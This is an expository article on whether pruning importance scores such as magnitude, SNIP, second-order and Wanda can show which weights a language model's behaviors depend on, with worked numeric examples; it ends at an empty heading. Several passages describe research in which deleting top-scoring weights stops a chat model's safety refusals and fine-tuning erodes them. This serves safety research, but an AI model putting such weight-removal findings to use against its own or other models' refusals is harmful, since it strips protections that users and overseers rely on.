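# Can weight importance scores built for pruning show what a model's behavior depends on?

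## What pruning scores were built for and what a dependence claim asserts

Pruning means setting some of a neural network's weights to zero, usually to make the network smaller or faster. A pruning method gives every weight an importance score, which predicts how much worse the network would perform without that weight, and removes the weights with the lowest scores. In recent years researchers have also started to score weights on examples of some behavior, such as refusing harmful requests or flattering the user, and to conclude that the behavior depends on the weights with the highest scores. To judge whether the scores can support that conclusion, we need to know what they measure and what "depends" means.

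### Weights, loss and calibration data

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all these models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token passes through the layers as a long list of numbers called its activations. Attention blocks move information between tokens, and feed-forward (MLP) blocks process each token separately. Both kinds of block do much of their computation by multiplying activations by weight matrices. A weight matrix has one row per output and one column per input, so the entry in row *i* and column *j* sets how strongly input *j* affects output *i*.

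A *weight* is one such entry. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) calls single entries "neurons", a word that elsewhere means a whole unit of the network together with all its incoming weights.

The *loss* measures how badly the network predicts. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct text. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss. The *gradient* of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes when each weight changes slightly. One forward and one backward pass through the network compute the gradient for all weights at once. *Sparsity* is the share of weights that pruning has set to zero.

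Most scores also need *calibration data*, which are examples that the researcher runs through the network to measure activations or gradients. For pruning, these are samples of ordinary text. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, used 128 sequences from C4, a large collection of web text. The scores rank weights by their part in producing the calibration data, whether that is web text or a set of refusals. Researchers may therefore be tempted to use pruning scores to find the weights that a behavior such as refusal depends on.

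### A short history of importance scores

In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky scored whole units of small networks. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Measuring this directly takes a full pass through the training data for every unit, so they estimated it from a derivative. They wanted the scores both to trim networks and to understand them. They suggested that a trimmed network that handled 95% of cases by a simple rule might be more useful to a researcher than a complicated one that handled them all.

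A year later Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, moved from units to weights and asked what became the field's standard question, which weights can be deleted with the least increase in error. They called the change in error from deleting a weight its saliency. Their digit-recognition network had only about 2,600 free parameters, but an exact second-order estimate required a matrix of some 6.5 million terms. They therefore assumed that the effect of deleting several weights is the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone. The predictions held until they had deleted about 800 parameters, roughly 30%. After that the true error rose faster than predicted, partly because the omitted interactions began to matter.

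Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning* (1992), thought that interactions between weights mattered, and found them to be strong in every problem they examined. Their clearest example is a nine-weight network that had learned XOR, the function that is on when exactly one of two inputs is on. They compared three methods for choosing a weight to delete: ranking weights by size, Optimal Brain Damage, and their own method. Each method selected a different weight. Only the deletion selected by their own method left a network that could still compute XOR, and retraining could not restore the function in the other two networks.

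By 2015, the motive for pruning was hardware efficiency. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Tran and colleagues (2015) pointed out that fetching a number from off-chip memory takes over a hundred times as much energy as multiplying with it. They cut the image classifier AlexNet from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, with no loss of accuracy, by repeatedly removing the smallest weights and retraining the rest. In *SNIP*, Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) avoided the repeated rounds by scoring every weight once, before training, according to how sensitive the loss was to its presence. One of their small digit classifiers, trained with 98% of its weights removed, had an error rate of 0.8%, compared with 0.9% for the full network.

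Retraining a language model with billions of weights is usually too expensive, so Sun and colleagues designed their score, Wanda, for pruning without retraining. When Wanda was used to remove half the weights of the 65-billion-weight LLaMA model, average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 66.97% to 66.67%. Accuracy fell further in the 7-billion-weight version, from 59.99% to 54.21%, though removing that model's smallest weights instead lowered it to 46.94%.

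The formulas changed over these decades, but their aim hardly did. In *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, Feng, Tao and Wang (2024) trace most of the field's criteria to one objective, removing the weights whose absence raises the training loss least. They also tested that objective on about 37,000 models and found that, on modern networks, the loss right after pruning barely predicts performance after retraining. This matters less for locating a behavior, which involves no retraining. The earlier studies they cite are more worrying for that purpose, because they found that removing the smallest weights, or even random ones, matched or beat criteria with a stronger theoretical basis. A good compression result is therefore weak evidence that the score used ranks weights correctly.

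### From sparing weights to locating behavior

A compression benchmark mostly tests the bottom of a score's ranking. If half the weights can be removed and the average loss stays low, the score works for compression, even if the order among the remaining weights is badly wrong. Localization uses the top of the ranking, often the top few percent, which the benchmark barely tests.

Researchers gradually began using pruning scores to study what a model's behavior depends on. Lee and colleagues already argued that the connections SNIP keeps are relevant to the task. When they computed scores from images of the digit 0 alone, the surviving first-layer weights formed the shape of a 0. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) used the SNIP score to extract the parts of an image network that compute a given feature. *ConceptPrune* (2024) reversed Wanda's usual procedure, deleting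 the highest-scoring weights to erase a concept from an image generator.

Wei and colleagues explicitly move from pruning scores to claims about behavior in language models. They write that a small score indicates that deleting the weight has negligible impact on the calibration examples, and that one can "attribute the specific behavior of the model" to the weights with large scores. The score was designed to estimate the impact of deleting a weight on those examples. Attributing the behavior to high-scoring weights is a new claim that does not follow from that estimate.

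One reason is that a weight can score high on refusals because it matters for everything. To refuse a request, a model has to read it and reply in grammatical English. When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights that scored highest on refusals, the model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six language tasks also fell, from 0.58 to about 0.35. They concluded that they had to separate the weights specific to refusals from those the model needs generally before attributing anything. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which concerns evidence about how models explain their own decisions, makes the general point that an attribution method will single out a component even when it matters for fluent text in general rather than for the behavior being studied.

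The opposite error is also possible, because a behavior can depend on a component with a low score. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network on sixteen input patterns that followed one rule with a single exception. One hidden unit came to handle the rule and another the exception. Over the whole training set, the rule unit had a relevance of 1.49 and the exception unit only 0.17. Pruning by relevance would therefore remove the exception unit first, and the network would still get fifteen of the sixteen patterns right, but it would fail on the exception, which depends completely on that unit. *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019) reports a similar pattern in large image classifiers. Average accuracy does not show which images pruning affects most, and those images are ones that people also find harder to classify. Drawing the calibration data from the behavior itself reduces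 this problem but does not remove it if the behavior has rare forms of its own.

Estimating the effect of many deletions from single-weight scores assumes that deleting weights one by one has the same effect as deleting them together (Gollini Navarrete, Cuadrado Ávila and colleagues, 2025, *What Scalable Second-Order Information Knows for Pruning at Initialization*). Suppose two weights each add 2 to the input of a unit that switches on above 1. The unit stays on if either weight is deleted, because its input is still 2, but switches off if both are deleted and the input falls to 0. Each weight looks expendable by itself, yet the unit needs at least one of them. Because of such interactions, one-at-a-time scores can miss the weights a behavior depends on when it has a backup route.

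Finally, some design choices that are harmless in compression affect a map of where a behavior sits in the model. Sun and colleagues compare weights only within the same row of a matrix and remove the same percentage from each row, because doing so preserved accuracy in language models. Wei and colleagues keep the row-by-row comparison when they select the top-scoring weights. Their initial selection therefore includes a fixed share of every row, regardless of where the behavior sits, so the even spread of those weights across the network results from the method and isn't a finding about the model.

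### Six things "depends on" can mean

Suppose a team collects a chat model's refusals to help with fraud, uses them to score the importance of every weight, and selects the top 1%. "Refusal depends on these weights" could then mean any of the following, listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

1. The score predicts that deleting a given weight would change the loss. *Example:* setting one entry of one matrix to zero should make the recorded refusals slightly less probable.
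2. Deleting the whole set does stop the behavior (necessity). *Example:* with the set at zero and everything else in place, the model explains how to commit the fraud.
3. Deleting the set stops little else (selectivity). *Example:* the same altered model summarizes a news article as well as before.
4. Other data for the same behavior would pick the same set (stability). *Example:* a fresh sample of refusals leads to nearly the same weights.
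5. The set alone produces the behavior (sufficiency). *Example:* with every weight outside the set at zero, the model still refuses.
6. The weights store the behavior, so that editing or freezing them controls it (storage). *Example:* with the set frozen, further training on other tasks leaves refusal intact.

Each claim needs its own evidence, and the sections below cover the claims in roughly this order. The prediction can be calculated without deleting any weights. To show necessity and selectivity, researchers have to delete the selected weights, then test the target behavior and others. To show stability, they have to repeat the selection with different data. Sufficiency requires deleting every weight outside the set, and storage requires editing or retraining the model to see whether the behavior changes with the weights.

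A claim higher in this order does not necessarily imply the ones below it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, defines a set of components as necessary if the behavior disappears when the set is removed, and as sufficient if the behavior occurs when only that set is active. If a network holds two redundant copies of a mechanism, each copy can be sufficient and neither is necessary. The complete network is trivially both necessary and sufficient for everything it does, so these claims are interesting only for small sets.

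Selectivity and sufficiency even conflict. To get a selective set, a team excludes the weights that general language ability needs. The remaining weights can hardly process a request on their own, so they can hardly produce a refusal. For a behavior that depends on language as much as refusal does, a set that passes the selectivity test is likely to fail a strict sufficiency test.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) examines how much a successful deletion shows, using refusal as its example. It uses a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates observed associations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a single case. An intervention that changes refusal shows that intervening there has this effect under the tested conditions. It does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal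 mechanism, or that the result will hold for new kinds of jailbreak (prompts built to get around a model's safeguards). An importance score does not fit neatly on this ladder, because it predicts the effect of an intervention that nobody has yet carried out. By itself, it therefore supports less than a deletion does.

Papers often leave these limits unstated. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten papers on the internal mechanisms of models and found that none had a section stating the assumptions its causal claims required. Many still presented ablation effects and similar measurements as causal support. In a second audit, two human coders reviewed thirty papers and found a similar pattern, although the exact counts depended on the coding rules.

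The widest gap is between showing that deleting a part selectively breaks a behavior and showing that the part stores that behavior. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) demonstrates this gap on a machine whose design engineers understand completely, the 3,510-transistor chip of an early Atari game console. The study disabled the transistors one at a time in simulation and checked whether each of three games, including Donkey Kong, would still start. Disabling 1,565 of them made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling some of the rest stopped only one game, so each of those transistors was necessary for that game and, among the three tested, selective for it. Yet none of them stores Donkey Kong or either of the other games, because they implement simple operations such as addition, which one game happened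 to need at a point where the others did not.

Wei and colleagues found a version of this gap in a language model. After identifying weights whose removal ended refusals, they froze the weights most important for safety and fine-tuned the model on harmless instructions, which is known to erode refusals. The refusals still broke down in all but the mildest case. They suggest that fine-tuning created new routes around the frozen weights. If so, refusal depended on those weights in the original model, but freezing them was not enough to preserve it.

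## How magnitude, gradient, SNIP and Wanda scores are computed and what each estimates

All six of these claims start from a ranking of weights. Ideally, weights would be ranked by how much the loss on the calibration data rises when each one alone is set to zero, which Le Cun and colleagues called *saliency*. Lee and colleagues point out that measuring this directly takes a separate pass through the data for every weight. A model with seven billion weights would need about seven billion passes. To avoid this, some importance scores estimate saliency from the slope or curvature of the loss. Others use a quantity that is easier to compute and that researchers hope will put the weights in a similar order.

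### One unit and two weights

This example uses a single unit with two inputs, the setting in which Sun and colleagues motivate Wanda. Its output is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 0.2 and inputs x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 10. The weight w₁ contributes 0.3 and w₂ contributes 2.0, so y = 2.3. With a target of t = 2.4, the loss ½(y − t)² is 0.005.

With only two weights, we can delete each one and measure how much the loss rises. Deleting w₁ lowers the output to 2.0 and raises the loss by 0.075, to 0.08. Deleting w₂ lowers the output to 0.3 and raises the loss by 2.2, to 2.205. The unit depends on w₂ about thirty times as much as on w₁, even though w₁ is fifteen times larger.

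The table gives the scores for both weights. In the formulas, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weight, H is the curvature (how fast the gradient changes as the weight changes), and ‖x‖ is the size of the weight's input over the calibration data.

| Score | Formula | What it requires | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | ∣w∣ | the weights alone | 3 | 0.2 |
| Gradient size | ∣g∣ | a forward and a backward pass | 0.01 | 1.0 |
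| SNIP | ∣w·g∣ | a forward and a backward pass | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| Second-order | ½w²H | an estimate of the curvature | 0.045 | 2.0 |
| Wanda | ∣w∣·‖x‖ | a forward pass | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| True deletion cost | loss without w − loss with w | a separate pass for each weight | 0.075 | 2.2 |

Only magnitude ranks w₁ above w₂. The other scores correctly rank w₂ higher, but none matches the true ratio of 29. The score for w₂ is about 7 times the score for w₁ with SNIP and Wanda, 44 times with the second-order score, and 100 times with gradient size.

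### Magnitude and gradient size

Ranking weights by magnitude correctly orders their effects on a unit's output if the unit's inputs are all about the same size, but in large language models they are not. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, once models reach about six billion weights, a few activation dimensions carry values around 100 times larger than typical ones. A small weight on such an input can affect the output more than a large weight on a typical input. Hassibi and Stork had already warned that small weights can be necessary for low error.

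A more basic problem with using magnitude to locate a behavior is that it uses no data, so it ranks the weights the same way whether the behavior is refusing requests or writing poetry. Researchers who study behavior therefore use it mostly as part of other scores, or to build control sets of weights that match the selected weights in magnitude.

Gradient size, which Gollini Navarrete and colleagues include as a baseline, depends on the data. In the example, the gradient for each weight is (y − t) times its input, which gives −0.01 for w₁ and −1.0 for w₂. These values estimate how the loss would change if each weight moved by the same small amount, but deletion moves w₁ by 3 and w₂ by 0.2. A weight that is already zero can have a large gradient, even though deleting it changes nothing. Gradient size is a reasonable guide to which weights the next training step would change most, but those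 are not necessarily the weights the model's present behavior depends on.

### SNIP as the first term of a Taylor expansion

A Taylor expansion predicts a function's value some distance away from its slope and curvature at the current point. Treat the loss L as a function of one weight, whose current value is w. Deleting the weight means moving it to zero, a step of −w, so

L(0) = L(w) − w·g + ½w²H − …

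where the dots stand for terms in w³ and higher powers. Moving L(w) to the left-hand side gives the deletion cost:

L(0) − L(w) ≈ −w·g + ½w²H

SNIP keeps only the term w·g and, in its original form, drops the sign.

Lee and colleagues derived the formula differently. They multiplied each weight by a variable c, which is 1 if the weight is present and 0 if it is absent. They then let c vary continuously between 0 and 1 and calculated how fast the loss changes with c at c = 1. By the chain rule, this rate is w·g. The score therefore measures the effect of shrinking a weight by a tiny fraction and scales that effect up to the whole weight. For example, shrinking w₂ by a thousandth of its value raises the loss by 0.000202, and multiplying that by a thousand gives about 0.2, its SNIP score.

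Deleting w₂ increases the loss by 2.2, eleven times the SNIP estimate. As w₂ shrinks, the output moves away from the target and the loss climbs more and more steeply, but the SNIP estimate uses only the initial rate of increase. The curvature term, ½ × 0.2² × 100, accounts for the remaining 2.0.

This error gets worse as the network fits the data better. If the target were 2.3, the unit's output would be exactly right. The loss would be at its minimum, where its slope is zero, so every weight would have a SNIP score of zero. Yet deleting w₂ would raise the loss by 2.0. Lee and colleagues built SNIP for untrained networks, where slopes are rarely close to zero, but researchers who look for behaviors apply it to trained models.

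The same problem arises when a language model is nearly certain of the calibration text. If the model gives a token probability p, the slope and curvature of −log p both shrink toward zero as p approaches 1. A token with a probability of 0.999 therefore adds almost nothing to any weight's score. Calibration sets for a behavior often consist of text the model wrote itself. For example, the refusals that Wei and colleagues used came from Llama-2-7B-chat, one of the two models they studied. Scores from such data come mainly from the tokens the model was less sure of, which may not be the tokens that make the response a refusal.

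### The second-order score and its cheap substitutes

Le Cun and colleagues scored weights by the curvature term, ½w²H, instead of the slope term that SNIP uses. They reasoned that a network at the end of training sits at a minimum of its average loss, where the slope is zero. They also ignored interactions between weights and assumed that terms beyond the curvature are negligible. In the two-weight example, adding the slope and curvature terms gives the exact change in loss from deleting either weight alone, because the loss is quadratic. A language model's loss is not quadratic, so even the sum of both terms is an approximation.

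Gollini Navarrete and colleagues score weights by adding the slope and curvature terms, as |w·g + ½w²H|. Deleting a weight changes it by −w, so the slope term should have a minus sign. With the plus sign, w₂ in the example scores 1.8, but deleting it actually raises the loss by 2.2.

Second-order scores require the curvature, which takes a lot of computation to find exactly. Hutchinson's method estimates it instead. It draws a random list of +1s and −1s, one per weight, and computes the product of the full matrix of second derivatives with this list, which takes about as much computation as a gradient. It then multiplies the result entry by entry by the same list and averages over several draws. The contributions of other weights cancel on average, which leaves an estimate of each weight's own curvature.

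A common and convenient alternative, the empirical Fisher estimate, replaces H with the average squared gradient over the calibration examples, but it does not correct SNIP's error. In the example, the squared gradient for w₂ is 1.0 and the true curvature is 100, so the score is 0.02 instead of 2.0. With the target at 2.3, the score is zero. This happens because w² times the average of g² equals the average of (w·g)², so the "second-order" score uses the same products as SNIP but squares them instead of taking their absolute values.

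Hassibi and Stork instead estimated how much the loss would rise if the remaining weights could readjust after the deletion. In the example, raising w₁ from 3 to 23 would bring the output back to 2.3 after w₂ is deleted, so on this criterion deleting w₂ would not raise the loss. This estimate is useful to an engineer who plans to adjust the network after pruning, but of little use to someone who wants to know what the current model relies on.

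### Wanda as the change in a layer's output

Wanda is based on a different objective, keeping the output of one layer close to what it was before pruning. Suppose a matrix W multiplies the activations of many tokens, and X_j is the list of values that input j takes on those tokens. Deleting the weight W_ij changes only output i, and on each token it changes that output by W_ij times the value of input j. The squares of these changes, summed over all tokens, equal W_ij²·‖X_j‖², where ‖X_j‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared values in X_j. The Wanda score |W_ij|·‖X_j‖ is the square root of this total.

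Wanda therefore gives the exact change in the layer's output when one weight is deleted, but only an approximation when several weights in the same row are deleted. For example, the squared changes for w₁ and w₂ are 0.09 and 4.0, which sum to 4.09, but deleting both weights changes the output by 2.3, and 2.3² is 5.29.

Sun and colleagues also derive the Wanda score from SparseGPT, an earlier pruning method that needs more computation and takes correlations between inputs into account. Without those correlations and a small stabilizing constant, the SparseGPT score reduces to the square of the Wanda score. They describe Wanda as something like Le Cun and colleagues' method applied to each unit separately, with the unit's own output in place of the training loss. This fits the two-weight example, where the loss is a squared error on the unit's own output. Half the squared Wanda scores are 0.045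 and 2.0, the same as the second-order scores in the table.

Wanda's formula doesn't include the loss or anything else computed after the layer, although in a real network the behavior happens many layers later. In the example, the Wanda scores are 0.3 and 2.0 whether the target is 2.4, 2.3 or 1,000. They would stay the same even if the next layer multiplied y by zero, which would make both weights useless. SNIP does account for the loss. For a single token, the gradient of the loss with respect to W_ij is the value of input j times the rate at which the loss changes with output i, so the SNIP score is the Wanda score times the size of that rate. The rate in the example is −0.1, so the SNIP scores are 0.03 and 0.2.

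Wanda is also limited for localization because the calibration data affect its scores only through the input norms, and all the weights in a column share the same norm. A square matrix with 4,096 inputs holds about 16.8 million weights, but the data contribute just 4,096 numbers to their scores. Within a column, Wanda always ranks weights by magnitude, whatever behavior the data show. When Sun and colleagues removed half the weights of LLaMA-7B by comparing weights within columns, magnitude, SparseGPT and Wanda all selected the same weights and gave the same perplexity, 8.86. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.) A Wanda ranking for refusals can therefore differ from one for poetry only because some input channels are more active in one than in the other.

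In *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Yang and colleagues (2026) aimed to make models less willing to lie on instruction. They measured the norm of each input channel on prompts that ask for false answers and on matching prompts that ask for true ones. For each channel, they calculated 0.27 times the "false" norm minus 0.73 times the "true" norm, then multiplied this contrast by the magnitude of each weight applied to that channel. The contrast is positive only if the "false" norm is more than about 2.7 times the "true" norm. This formula selected almost entirely different weights from those selected by a set difference between two separate rankings, with an IoU (shared weights divided by all weights in either set) of at most 0.04. Both rules use weight magnitudes and channel norms, so the way a researcher combines them can determine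 almost entirely which weights are selected.

### Why single-weight scores do not add up

Scores that rate weights one at a time can miss the importance of weights that can substitute for each other, like the two inputs of the switching unit described earlier. For example, suppose a unit outputs min(1, w₁ + w₂) and both weights equal 1. Deleting either weight leaves the output at 1, but deleting both reduces it to 0.

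Better estimates of the individual effects would not help, since zero is the correct value for each. A second-order estimate that includes interactions would not help either, because the two weights sum to 2, well above the cap, so small changes have no effect and every slope and curvature is zero. Wanda fails in the opposite direction. It gives each weight a score of 1, the same score each would get if there were no cap and each contributed half the output.

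Adding up the effects of deleting each weight alone can also overstate the effect of deleting them together. For example, if one weight feeds into another, the output might be w₁ × w₂, with both weights equal to 1. Deleting either one reduces the output from 1 to 0, so the individual effects add up to 2, but deleting both reduces the output by only 1.

The weights interact even in the simple two-weight example. Deleting one weight alone raises the loss by 0.075, and deleting the other alone raises it by 2.2, for a sum of 2.275. Deleting both raises it by 2.875. The extra 0.6 comes from the cross term w₁w₂H₁₂, where H₁₂ measures how changing one weight alters the slope of the loss with respect to the other.

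*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) uses a SNIP-type score to choose 1,000 weights that support a model's deference to users' false beliefs. It also gives an approximation for the effect of deleting a set of weights of any size. To first order, the effect is the sum of the weights' scores. The second-order correction adds a term for each weight's own curvature and a term for each pair of weights in the set. The paper points out that interactions between weights can matter even when only a few among billions are deleted, because those few can lie in a direction in which the loss curves sharply.

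Testing every combination of weights is infeasible, since a model with seven billion weights has about 24 quintillion pairs alone. Feng and colleagues could search every combination only in a tiny digit classifier with ten filters or units per layer. It helps in part to recompute scores as weights are deleted, so that a backup weight's score rises once the weight it backs up is gone. Wanda does some of this in ordinary pruning, because it measures each layer's inputs after pruning the layers before it. Shapira and colleagues instead computed all scores on the original model and deleted the 1,000 weights together. They used the scores only to choose the weights, and measured the effects by deleting them. They may therefore have missed weights that matter, but the approximation does not distort the effects they report.

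### Keeping or dropping the sign

The sign of w·g indicates whether deleting a weight should raise or lower the loss. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, rank weights by w·g, so a negative score marks a weight whose deletion should make the harmful responses less likely. Shapira and colleagues use −w·g, so the same weight has a positive score. Combining code from one project with a formula from the other without accounting for this difference can reverse the ranking and select the weights that suppress the behavior.

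The original SNIP score drops the sign because it is computed before training, when a weight that strongly affects the loss in either direction is worth keeping, since training can still adjust it. That reason doesn't apply to localization in a trained model, where the weights are no longer being adjusted. If a weight has a large absolute score on refusals, deleting it might make refusals less likely or more likely, and the score doesn't show which. A list of the top absolute scorers can therefore mix weights that produce the behavior with weights that oppose it.

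Signed scores are more informative, but the sign can be wrong. If the target in the example were 2.2, slightly below the output of 2.3, the slope would imply that a smaller output is better, and the estimated effect of deleting w₂ would be a 0.2 drop in the loss. Deleting it would actually push the output far below the target and raise the loss by 1.8. A signed score is reliable only if the slope at the current weight still describes the loss when the weight reaches zero.

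### Averaging over examples

A calibration set has many examples, so the researcher must also decide whether to take absolute values before or after averaging scores across them. Suppose a weight scores +1 on one example and −1 on another. Averaging first gives 0, which makes the weight look irrelevant, but taking absolute values first gives an average of 1, which makes it look important.

Papers that report a "SNIP score" differ in how they combine scores across examples. Lee and colleagues average over the batch and then take the absolute value, while Wei and colleagues take the absolute value for each example and then average. Shapira and colleagues average signed scores for the behavior they want to remove, because they want weights whose deletion changes the loss in a consistent direction. For the abilities they want to protect, they average absolute scores, because a large change in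 either direction could do damage.

Averaging signed scores also takes less computation than averaging their absolute values. The signed average equals w times the gradient of the average loss, as Orgad and colleagues note, so one backward pass can cover a whole batch. Averaging absolute values requires a separate gradient for every example.

Neither averaging the signed estimates nor averaging their absolute values recovers the true increase in loss. Suppose two calibration examples have the same inputs but targets of 2.4 and 2.2. For w₂, the signed estimates are +0.2 and −0.2, which average to 0, and their absolute values average to 0.2. Deleting w₂ actually raises the loss by 2.2 on the first example and 1.8 on the second, an average of 2.0. Le Cun and colleagues had this situation in mind for a fully trained network, where the gradients from individual examples cancel and only the curvature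 term is left.

If a model samples responses at random from its own probabilities, signed scores averaged over those responses contain only sampling noise. The gradients of −log p average to zero over all the responses the model could give, because making some more likely makes others less likely. Signed scores become informative when the researcher selects among the responses or takes them from another source. Shapira and colleagues kept only the cases in which the model gave in to the user, and Orgad and colleagues collected harmful responses from a jailbroken version of the model.

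### Which weights compete with each other

Once every weight has a score, the researcher has to decide which weights to rank against each other. Lee and colleagues rank all the weights in a network together, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues take the top 4% of each matrix, and Sun and colleagues and Wei and colleagues rank within each row. The choice matters for compression. When Sun and colleagues removed half of LLaMA-7B's weights by Wanda score, perplexity was 7.26 when they compared weights within rows and 7.95 when they compared them across each layer. They found no similar advantage for rows in image classifiers.

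Comparisons of magnitude or Wanda scores across rows, matrices or layers also call for care, because they partly reflect how training happened to distribute scale. The same function can often be written with different weights. In many feed-forward blocks, for example, one can multiply a row of one matrix by 10 and divide the weights applied to its output by 10 without changing the model's behavior. Magnitude and Wanda scores in that row rise tenfold, while SNIP scores stay the same because the gradients fall by the same factor as the weights rise. Rankings within the row do not change under any of the three scores.

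Shapira and colleagues deal with differences of scale by converting scores to percentile ranks within each matrix before pooling them across the model. Every matrix has the same share of its weights in its own top percentile, so each contributes to the final list roughly in proportion to its size. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models they studied, a list of 1,000 weights would include about eight from each feed-forward matrix and two or three from each query matrix, in every layer. As with row-by-row selection, the method itself produces this even spread.

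A quota can also overstate how many weights matter. In Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues' method, some matrices have too few weights with positive contrast scores to fill their 4% quota, so the rule adds weights with zero or slightly negative scores. The researchers found that these added weights had no effect of their own, and that the weights with positive scores did as well alone as the full selection.

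### Which tokens count

Ordinary pruning uses every token of the calibration text. When scoring weights for a particular behavior, the researcher can use the prompt, the response or both. Wei and colleagues compute the SNIP loss on the response only, and for Wanda they discard the activations from the prompt. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues measure activations only on the prompts, so they don't need responses.

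SNIP and Wanda scores can differ even when both are restricted to the response. A weight can influence the response through its effect on the prompt tokens, because later tokens use what the model computed earlier. SNIP's gradient of the response loss includes that influence, but Wanda's input norms do not when they are measured only on response tokens. For example, if a weight helps mark a request as harmful while the model processes the prompt, but its input is small during the response, the same set of refusals could give it a high SNIP score and a low Wanda score.

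The length of the response also affects the scores. In a long refusal, the first few words establish that the model is refusing, and the rest is mostly explanation in ordinary English. Wei and colleagues therefore prepared two versions of their safety data, one with the full responses and one with only the opening judgment, such as "I am sorry". Shapira and colleagues prompt the model for a single option letter, so nearly all of the loss comes from the decision itself.

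Wanda scores also depend on text length, because a norm grows with the number of tokens. An input that is constantly 1 has a norm of 2 over four tokens and 4 over sixteen. Within one dataset, this multiplies every channel by a similar factor and hardly changes the ranking, but it can distort a comparison between two datasets. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues reduce the problem by computing a norm for each prompt and averaging these, instead of pooling all tokens as Sun and colleagues do. Their prompts asking for lies were still somewhat longer than those asking for the truth. They calculate that this alone could raise a channel's ratio by a factor of up to 1.26, far below their threshold of 2.7. For a second behavior, giving sexist answers when instructed to, they also tried thresholds as low as 1.1, and a similar length difference would be enough to push a channel over that threshold.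 Dividing each norm by the square root of the number of tokens removes the effect.

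## Separating weights one behavior needs from weights every behavior needs

Even if a researcher has a reliable score for every weight on a set of refusals, many of the highest-scoring weights will be ones that any fluent answer needs, because a model has to write English to refuse.

Wanda multiplies a weight's absolute value by the norm of its input channel, so a weight can score high on refusals even if its input is no more active there than on other text. Suppose one input channel has a norm of 100 on every kind of text, while another has a norm of 2 on ordinary text and 4 on refusals. On refusals, a weight of 0.1 scores 10 if it multiplies the first channel and 0.4 if it multiplies the second, even though only the second channel is more active on refusals. SNIP has a similar problem, because most of the tokens that contribute to the loss are ordinary words.

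Wei and colleagues ranked weights once on refusals and once on harmless instructions. Judging from the set sizes they report, equally large sets from the top of the two rankings had between a third and just over half of their weights in common. Sets from two unrelated rankings would have had only a few percent in common.

### Super weights

*The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an extreme case, in which removing a single weight leaves a model hardly able to produce language. The paper calls such weights super weights. Llama-7B has one among its roughly seven billion weights.

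| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| Delete the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Delete the 7,000 largest other weights | 69.2% | 6.1 |
| Delete the super weight but restore the activation it creates | 50.1% | 721 |

Some of the 7,000 other weights were larger than the super weight, but the super weight stands out because it multiplies an unusually large input. The product is an enormous activation. The weight is in an early feed-forward block, in the matrix that writes the block's result back into the token's activations. Each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, so the enormous activation persists through the rest of the network, at the same size and position whatever the prompt. Deleting the weight shrinks this activation by 75%. Restoring the activation while leaving the weight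 deleted recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways.

Deleting the super weight shifts the model's probability from meaningful words to very common ones. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4%. After the deletion, its top prediction is "the", at 9.0%.

In Llama-2-7B-chat, Yu and colleagues found the super weight at the same position as in the base model, so it predates the training that taught the model to refuse. Deleting it would presumably end refusals along with everything else, so it would pass a test of necessity for refusal, flattery, or any other behavior that involves writing. Some measures would record only a loss of refusal. Wei and colleagues, for instance, counted a model as having failed to refuse whenever its response lacked typical refusal phrases, which gibberish also lacks.

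In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) deleted super weights at published positions in five models, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, deleting two weights raised perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951. Accuracy on grade-school science questions fell from 60.6% to 27.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In five other models, they chose two weights by size, and deleting those had no measurable effect, even in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose top weights are larger than OLMo-1B's (1.20 against 0.83).

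Subramanian and colleagues conclude that the collapse does not occur in all language models. Their experiment can't establish this because they did not try both ways of choosing weights on the same model, so the five unaffected models may have super weights that a ranking by size misses. The results suggest that size is a poor guide to importance, which Yu and colleagues had already shown more directly by comparing weights within one model.

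Yu and colleagues locate super weights by looking for a spike in a matrix's input and a matching spike in its output, but these spikes don't prove that a weight is important. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, applied this search to four mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks called experts. All four had spikes, but deleting the weights behind them stopped only one model, Qwen3-MoE, from writing coherently. Some spikes appeared with a single demonstration prompt and vanished when Wesel averaged over 100 varied prompts. The weights that mattered were in three experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had already identified as indispensable.

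### Importance, size and trainability

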